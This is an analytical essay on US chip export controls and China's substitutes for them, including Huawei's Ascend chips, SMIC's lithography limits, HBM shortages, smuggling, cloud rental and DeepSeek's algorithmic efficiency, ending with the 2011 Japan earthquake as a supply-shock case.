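EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The older machines that China can buy use deep ultraviolet light, at 193 nanometres. A factory can print finer lines than this light normally allows by splitting the pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another on the same layer. Each exposure takes machine time and must line up with the one before, so the factory processes fewer wafers and ruins more of the chips on them.

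Patel and colleagues note that ASML's older NXT:1980 machine can make 7-nanometre-class chips if someone ignores or subsidises the cost. Anyone who assumed that Chinese factories would stop where commercial ones do would have repeated the mistake made about low-grade Soviet ore.

The waste is worst for large dies, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, of which 70 per cent work. At the same density of defects,

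share of dies that work = 0.7^(area ÷ 137),

so only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei has adapted its designs accordingly. The 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. In this example the change would raise the share that work from 18 to 35 per cent, so each wafer would produce twice as much usable silicon. The cost is a smaller processor.

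At that yield, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would provide about 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects would take about 43,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues' conservative forecast of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 is 60,000 wafers a month, so Huawei would need about 6 per cent of the year's output. So although SMIC's lack of EUV machines makes each chip worse and more expensive, it is not what limits the number of chips made in 2026.

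Older machines limit how good SMIC's chips can be. Its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors, the tiny switches that carry out calculations, into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030. SMIC could narrow it with still more exposures, but only by making fewer wafers at a higher cost.

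### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 of the company's 910C chips to work together on one model. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
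| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Compute | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times Nvidia's | – |
| Power | about 560 kilowatts | about 140 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's, but it uses more than five times as many chips and about four times as much power. Nvidia's compute figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and Huawei's power figure comes from heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*.

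The extra electricity is affordable. To match the 180 petaflops of Nvidia's system, Huawei's would draw about 340 kilowatts, 200 more than Nvidia's. Over a year, the difference is about 1.75 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $140,000 at an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia's 72 chips would cost about $2.9 million at roughly $40,000 each, Epoch AI's price for the B300, so the extra electricity each year would cost about 5 per cent as much as the chips. China also has plenty of generating capacity. Patel and colleagues write that it has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints".

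Networking takes Huawei more effort. Nvidia connects the chips inside its rack with copper cable. Huawei's chips fill 16 racks, so it needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and will link 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so messages between distant chips have to pass through shared and possibly congested links. The share of the theoretical compute that a customer gets will depend on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips, and Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't finish a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

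In a letter that December, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that comparing single systems is misleading because a country's total compute matters more. The objection is sound. The 812,000 chips that Huawei shipped in 2025 would have filled about 2,100 CloudMatrix systems, with as much compute as roughly 250,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips that year. Linking chips lets a Chinese company run a job that is too big for a few of them, but it uses more dies and memory per unit of compute. This eases a shortage of fast chips but worsens a shortage of memory.

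### Slower memory in place of HBM

Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor. The 950DT has HBM or something close to it and reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR reads at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the older 910C. From this speed and a picture of the chip, Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses a cheaper kind of memory, similar to phone memory. CXMT already makes that kind in large quantities.

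The 950PR can still be useful for the first of a language model's two stages, reading the question. In that stage, the model processes all the words together and does many calculations with each piece of data it fetches from memory, so memory bandwidth matters less. When it writes the answer, it produces one word or part of a word at a time and has to read its stored parameters again for each. If a model fills 128 gigabytes and the chip has to read all of it for every word, the 950PR could write at most 12 or 13 words a second for one user, and a chip with the 950DT's bandwidth could write at most 31.

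Huawei therefore puts the slower memory in the reading chip and saves its HBM for the writing chip, much as German engineers saved their ball bearings in 1943. The table of Huawei's 2026 production gives a rough idea of how well the slower memory replaces HBM. Making the 950PR as well as the chips that have HBM doubles the total number of chips, but raises total compute by about 76 per cent and total memory bandwidth by only 45 per cent.

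Customers seem willing to accept the trade-off. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, planned to order the 950PR after successful tests. Their interest is some evidence that such memory is suitable for serious AI work, although companies that can't easily buy Nvidia's best chips may order whatever they can get.

### Stockpiles

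Huawei relied largely on foreign parts in 2024 and 2025, which it had bought in advance or through intermediaries. It obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, including those on about $500 million of wafers ordered through another company, Sophgo, in violation of the export controls. The 2.9 million dies were enough for more than a million 910C chips.

Memory was easier to stockpile because the United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and that Chinese companies acquired 13 million in all. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. CXMT was expected to make only 2 million stacks in the whole of 2026. An estimate of China's delay that counted from the day of the announcement would have missed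 more than a year's supply of memory.

Most of these stockpiled stacks are of an older type that doesn't suit the 950DT, so Huawei has to keep building the 910C to use them. Epoch AI expects the company to use them up in 2026.

### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies can also keep using American chips. In 2025 Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI cards to China, 55 per cent of the market, while Chinese manufacturers together shipped 1.65 million.

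H200 exports could add much more. The H200 matches Nvidia's 2022 H100 in raw computing speed, so if all 879,000 licensed chips were H200s, they would provide about as much compute as Huawei's entire output in 2026. But the bureau's records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin (2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*) reported in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Kessler. Feith suggests that the Chinese government may have resisted the imports to make companies use Huawei's chips, or that buyers may have been getting better chips by other means. A forecaster who counted licences as supply would overestimate what China has, at least for the first half of 2026. China could still fall back on the licences if its domestic production disappoints.

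Smuggling is harder to measure. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the compute of one H100) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. SemiAnalysis now estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That much power would run about 11,000 of the Nvidia racks described earlier, or almost 800,000 chips, though many of the smuggled ones are probably older models. Everyone who handles smuggled chips takes a legal risk. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia.

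A company in China can rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or even the United States and use them over the internet, so no chips have to cross a border. A gap in the American rules apparently also let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy servers containing Blackwell chips, until the bureau said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

Renting is quick to arrange, which makes it a good replacement in an emergency, but a foreign government can end it just as quickly. The rule of November 2026 treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. By 5 December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm suggests that Chinese developers may move their training to data centres inside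 China and keep running finished models abroad. If so, demand for chips in China will rise just as Huawei is using up its stock of foreign memory.

### The memory shortage of autumn 2026

When Huawei overcomes one shortage, it tends to run into another. In 2024 it was short of dies because SMIC was struggling to increase production, so Huawei got them from TSMC. By 2025 it could have had more dies than it had HBM to use them with. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascend chips that year instead of 805,000.

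By September 2026 the shortage had raised chip prices. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Its competitor Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. Both companies raised prices because of the cost of HBM. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026) reports that Chinese chip companies were buying it on grey markets for several times what other buyers paid.

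These prices make the 950DT look like a worse replacement than it did earlier in the year. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, it matches Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it offers about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar and one-sixth of its compute. The high grey-market prices also show that Chinese companies can still get some foreign HBM if they pay enough, so its supply isn't fixed.

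Better chip designs won't relieve this shortage. Huawei announced in the same month that it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the version for training models will arrive three quarters early, but that Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

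SemiAnalysis expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, so much of the 2026 increase won't reach customers until 2027.

The next limit will probably be the processors themselves. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM into two parts that multiply together:

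ratio of compute = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM.

This is 73 × 2.7, or about 200, for 2026, and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. Huawei's disadvantage in memory shrinks by a factor of more than six, but its overall disadvantage only halves, because Nvidia's processors will be improving faster. Huawei could design chips with more processing power per gigabyte, but it would then need more silicon from SMIC, and wafer production could become the limit again.

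A forecast that extends the 2026 HBM shortage to the end of the decade would therefore use the wrong limit for the later years. The ratios also don't show how fast Huawei is growing. Its output using only Chinese HBM would rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around a million in 2028.

### How much compute China still lacks

Defenders of the controls can point out that all these replacements together have produced little compute by American standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at most. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which expects Huawei to make 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States.

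Much more smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers supplied to it, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, and the memory would cost over $40 billion. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia is making now.

The controls have also prevented Huawei from making a large part of what it could have produced. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM it could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100-equivalents. Its expected output is 22 per cent of that. Their forecast based on Chinese HBM was 300,000 chips at most, or 6 per cent. By these figures, the forecast overstated the loss, but Huawei is still expected to fall more than three-quarters short of its potential output. The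 comparison assumes that SMIC could make all the dies, which nobody has tested.

Feith argues that the effort put into smuggling and Chinese complaints about compute show that the policy is "biting". Both are good evidence of a shortage, as are HBM prices, but they can't show how many months of delay it causes. Neither can a comparison with Nvidia, which measures lag. Some projects need only a fixed amount of compute. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would take about six weeks of Huawei's 2026 output if the government gave the project first claim on the chips. The shortage is therefore likely to hold back a single large training run much less than the many experiments and millions of users that compete for the same chips.

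Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the controls help Huawei by giving it a protected market. Chinese manufacturers had 41 per cent of that market in 2025, partly because local governments encouraged buyers to choose domestic chips. Feith replies to the critics that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls. Those cases show that the government would have backed a domestic chip industry anyway, but not that the industry would have grown as fast if its customers had been free to buy from Nvidia.

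### Why limits on machines may last longer

An EUV machine is much harder to replace than a chip, which a buyer can smuggle in a few days or rent in a few minutes. Epoch AI expects that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030 and that SMIC will not get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until then. Feith calls EUV the clearest success of the controls. He thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important thing to restrict, because finished chips provide compute today, while machines let China make its own chips for years.

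The controls on other equipment are much weaker. Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China machines that American companies are barred from selling, and when the United States adds a restriction, its allies often match it six months later or not at all. Chinese factories stock up in the meantime. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was spending $7.3 billion a year and was the fourth-largest buyer in the world. CXMT has also stockpiled tools, so its memory production may keep growing for some time even if all new sales stop.

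Huawei is also trying to get round the EUV limit with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks one layer of processing circuits on another to fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. Huawei is using it first in a phone processor and reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre and 41 per cent lower power use.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter, and a stack works only if both dies do. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of small phone dies work, so 49 per cent of two-die stacks would work. For dies of 800 square millimetres, between 1 and 2 per cent of stacks would work, even before counting failures in joining the dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies in 2028.

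The export controls don't cover most of the machines needed to bond two layers together, and a Chinese company, Naura, introduced its own in March 2026. But the controls cover some of the equipment for etching and filling the vertical connections through the silicon, which Huawei will need if it wants to raise its yields or add a third layer.

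## Chips: replacing computing power with research and better algorithms

Chinese developers can respond to a chip shortage by finding more compute or by making models that need less. Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Raising it takes skilled researchers, time and some compute for experiments, but the chip controls restrict only the compute.

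### How DeepSeek trained a model on 2,048 chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek reports that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

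Most of the saving came from making the model sparse. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in separate groups known as experts, but it selects only a few experts for each token and so uses only 37 billion parameters. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips are overloaded while others have nothing to process. After each training step, DeepSeek's software makes overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and underused ones slightly more likely.

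DeepSeek also used 8 bits for many of the numbers instead of the usual 16. A chip then has half as much data to move and can do about twice as many multiplications a second. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

The H800's slow links were a bigger problem for a sparse model, whose experts sit on different machines and constantly exchange data. DeepSeek wrote software that lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while another batch is in transit. Suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the transfer takes 8. Doing one after the other takes 18 milliseconds, but doing both at once takes 10, so a faster link would save no time. The method stops working if the transfer takes longer than the calculation.

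Finally, DeepSeek used outputs from one of its R1 models, which reason at length before answering, to train V3 to imitate that reasoning. The whole final stage of V3's training, which included this step, took only 5,000 GPU-hours. A developer can also train on answers collected from a competitor's model, and so benefit from compute it never owned.

### Hunyuan-Large

The technology company Tencent had released a sparse model, Hunyuan-Large, a month before V3. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, found from Tencent's published files that it had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a legal chip that computes much more slowly than the H100 but has more memory. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) reports that the model performed comparably to Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model from the American company Meta.

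| | DeepSeek-V3 | Hunyuan-Large | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 389 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 52 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 7 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Calculations in training | about 3 × 10²⁴ | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁵ |

Tencent put more of its effort into data. About 1.5 trillion of the 7 trillion tokens were synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. Tencent's software generated questions from web pages, books and code, then rewrote them to be clearer and harder. Specialised models wrote the answers, and another model filtered out the bad ones. Most of this material covered subjects in which good human-written text is scarce, such as mathematics and programming.

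Tencent also used small experiments to choose the size of its final model. It trained a series of models with up to a billion active parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and extrapolated from the results. By Tencent's formula, the largest of these tests took about 1/3,600 as much computation as the final run. This research replaced some trial and error at full scale.

### What the $5.6 million left out

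DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the technical report, this figure excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes wages and the cost of training R1, the model V3 was trained to imitate.

These omissions matter when estimating how much compute a laboratory needs. A cluster of 2,048 chips provides almost 18 million GPU-hours a year, so if DeepSeek kept it busy all year, the final run used only 16 per cent of the total. A rival with only enough chips for the final run would not have known what to train.

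The figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours is plausible, though some people doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicted about 2.5 million. Meta's dense model took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and uses 11 times as many parameters per token, so sparsity alone could account for nearly all of the difference.

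### The argument over what DeepSeek showed

Gupta and colleagues call hardware controls futile, because better software lets Chinese companies train leading models on the weaker chips they can buy. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes more modestly from DeepSeek's V3 that even the most effective controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target. It also quotes the company's chief executive, who said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

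The modest conclusion is better supported. DeepSeek and Tencent both used American chips that the controls allowed at the time, so their models aren't evidence of what a laboratory could do without such chips. Meta's model is also a weak comparison, because other American developers may have been much more efficient. Chips remain valuable even to an efficient developer because, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. A developer that makes its methods ten times as efficient and gets ten times as many chips has a hundred times the effective compute. DeepSeek could presumably have trained a better model with more chips, and the delay depends on how much sooner it would have done so.

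Other Chinese companies also trained sparse models on small clusters. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Baidu used 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5, and MiniMax used 512 for three weeks for the final training stage of its M1 model. Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 showed that Chinese laboratories were still months behind American ones in 2026. But the scores don't show how much of the Chinese models' performance came from better algorithms and how much from smuggled, rented or stockpiled chips.

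### Making up a tenfold shortfall

To turn algorithmic efficiency into a delay, a forecaster needs to know how fast it improves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, which gave 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

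If a rival has a tenth of the compute it needs for some capability, the wait until a tenth is enough is

log(10) ÷ log(6) = 1.3 years.

The rival can do slightly better by starting before then. Suppose the full amount of compute would finish the training run in three months. With a tenth of it, a run that starts immediately takes 30 months, which is the single-chokepoint estimate and implies a delay of 27 months. If the rival instead waits ten months for better algorithms, the run takes just under seven months. It finishes after about 17 months in total, a delay of 14 months.

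The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got central estimates from fourfold to twentyfold, depending on which Llama family they used for k, and their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, using the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A reader objected in the paper's LessWrong discussion that this result comes mainly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which are easy to improve on. Progress used to be slower. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for one image-recognition task fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

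| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, lowest family | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, average | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, highest family | 20 times | 9 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

All these calculations assume that the rival gets better algorithms as fast as everyone else, which may be true if it can read about them in published papers. Otherwise it has to discover them with its own researchers and experiments, and the shortage of chips limits the experiments it can run.

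### Can researchers replace compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They collected data for 27 firm-years (one firm in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each firm-year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

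The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, so if wages double relative to the price of compute, laboratories use about six times as much compute per employee.

Their second model measures the input differently. As AI models grow, a laboratory may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So instead of the amount of compute, the second model uses the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the scale of its largest models, which is proportional to

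research compute ÷ compute used to train the largest models.

With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers could not make up for missing experiments at all.

The answers differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the largest models take ten times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Over the decade, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the input is compute, that share grew while the price fell, which is what one would expect if compute could replace labour. But if the input is frontier experiments, the share grew while the price rose, which is what one would expect if laboratories could not do without them.

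Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with different data:

| Data | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity of 0.89 is an important exception. When the elasticity is below one, no number of researchers can fully make up for a severe shortage of compute. By the constant-elasticity formula, a laboratory that spends half its research budget on compute and loses 90 per cent of that compute would continue its research at 46 per cent of the old pace if the elasticity were 2.58, 29 per cent if it were 0.89 and 10 per cent if it were zero.

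The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second model because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The data also come from laboratories that were choosing how much compute to buy as it became cheaper, so they show compute replacing researchers. Forecasting the effect of export controls requires knowing how well researchers can replace compute.

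The second model is more suitable for forecasting lag, because a rival can keep up with the leader only by running experiments at the leader's growing scale. A rival with a tenth of the leader's research compute can run only a tenth as many experiments of that size.

Delay is the extra time a rival needs to reach a fixed capability, and the scale of training needed to reach it shrinks as algorithms improve. If a rival has a tenth of the research compute but also needs training runs only a tenth as large, it can run as many full-scale experiments as before. The lost compute would then not slow it down, even if the elasticity were zero. The first model, or the second with this smaller scale, is therefore better for estimating delay.

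Results from small experiments can be misleading, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little or even do harm at low compute and become valuable only at large scale. In a hypothetical example, sparsity improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small training run and fourfold in one that is 100,000 times larger. A laboratory with only enough compute for the small run might discard the idea, unless it had seen someone else's large sparse model work.

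### The compute needed to find better algorithms

A simpler formula falls between these two results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

This is the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of one. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute would progress at 35 per cent of the pace, and would need 6.6 times as much research labour to make up the difference. If it had to find every improvement itself, it would need 3.6 years to make up the compute shortfall instead of 1.3. So whether Chinese researchers can learn from American and other foreign work may matter more to the delay than the exact rate of algorithmic progress.

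The result is sensitive to the weight on compute. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use a weight of 0.20, based on payrolls in American research organisations. That weight would leave the pace at 63 per cent, but it is probably too low for AI laboratories. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) calculated that a firm doing deep-learning research, the kind behind modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research generally.

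AI could also supply the research labour. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, using eight research tasks such as selecting training data. The tested model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a second AI, the same one in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had one H100 chip and 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts did the same job, at least two per task, and the best human result on each task was used for comparison.

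Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is the most direct evidence that better judgement can save experimental compute, but it may not apply to a chip shortage. A score of 2.3 means reaching the same result sooner on the same chip, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that it doesn't mean needing fewer chips. The tasks were small and had clear, quick scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method for four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The quality of the models' final results has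 improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months. None of the 540 solutions the researchers classified contained a genuinely new component.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it seemed to use experimental compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as three separate possible bottlenecks. A general chip shortage would leave less compute for all three. Chinese developers would also have to rely on weaker AI researchers if they couldn't use the best American models. Jaffe and Sherburn tested two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3, and neither was at the frontier when it came out.

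### The leader improves too

American laboratories benefit from better algorithms at least as much as Chinese laboratories do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) records how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

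That is about 34 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, or about six weeks of Huawei's output, could do it in 40 days. Even allowing for Huawei's less mature software, the size of a single training run is unlikely to keep Chinese laboratories from matching these models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more.

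The small training runs don't show that Anthropic could have managed with little compute overall. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has good reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. The evaluation group METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute lowers the share to less than half. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise assume that investment in compute leads to better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress.

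Shared ideas can therefore end a delay without reducing the lag. Suppose the leader and the rival both improve their algorithms sixfold a year, and the rival always has a tenth of the leader's compute. The rival reaches every capability about 15 months after the leader. If both also double their compute every year, the lag is 11 months. It shrinks further only if the rival improves faster than the leader or gets a larger share of the compute.

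Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and compute stays constant, that lag corresponds to a less than threefold disadvantage in compute. Yet Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu in 2025. Perhaps the gap in compute for individual training runs is much smaller than the gap in total spending. Or Chinese laboratories may catch up faster than the leaders advance, because they can copy methods that already work and learn from the outputs of better models.

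### Running the models

A developer that trains a model with less computing power still needs chips to run it once people want to use it. Training takes roughly three times as much calculation per token as running the same model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so running it for about 44 trillion tokens takes as much calculation as training it did. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would reach that total in 44 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its research, demand for tokens appeared in May 2026 to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

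Better algorithms can reduce the need for both calculation and memory. A sparse model needs less calculation for each answer, and Tencent reduced the memory that Hunyuan-Large uses to keep track of a conversation by nearly 95 per cent. But sparsity also increases the need for memory, because all the model's parameters have to be available even though each token uses only some of them. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At 8 bits each, the full set fills 671 gigabytes, which requires nine 80-gigabyte chips, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one. This trade-off is awkward for Chinese companies, which in 2026 were shorter of high-bandwidth memory than of processors.

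## When one missing input does set the date

Chinese companies found several ways to make up for missing chips, and the Soviet Union found uranium in the countries it occupied. But some programmes that lost an input have slowed almost exactly in step with it. Treating the denied input as a hard ceiling is reasonable under certain conditions, and the more of them hold, the safer the assumption is:

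- Almost none of the input gets through, and the rival can't restore the supply.
- The forecast ends before any replacement could be ready.
- The rival has already cut the less important uses, so any further loss falls on an important one.
- The replacements depend on the same scarce thing as the original.
- A replacement exists, but the rival doesn't know that it works.

### The 2011 earthquake

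On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-east Japan. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 per cent, and American factories suddenly lost parts they had been importing. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) used the disaster to measure how well those factories could manage without the parts.

They concentrated on the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, for which supplies from Japan made up 22 per cent of input costs, against 1 per cent for other firms. They had no monthly production figures, so they estimated each firm's output from its exports to Canada and Mexico, and compared the subsidiaries with other multinationals of similar size and industry. The subsidiaries' output fell almost one for one with their imports of parts. In May, output by this measure was 53 per cent below its earlier level. In the car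 industry, which does publish monthly production figures, output at Japanese-owned plants was almost 60 per cent below trend in May and recovered only in September.

A fall in step doesn't prove that replacement was impossible, because a factory that expects fewer parts and sends workers home cuts all its inputs together, even if it could easily have swapped one for another. But the subsidiaries kept roughly the same number of workers and still could not use their labour to make up for the missing parts.

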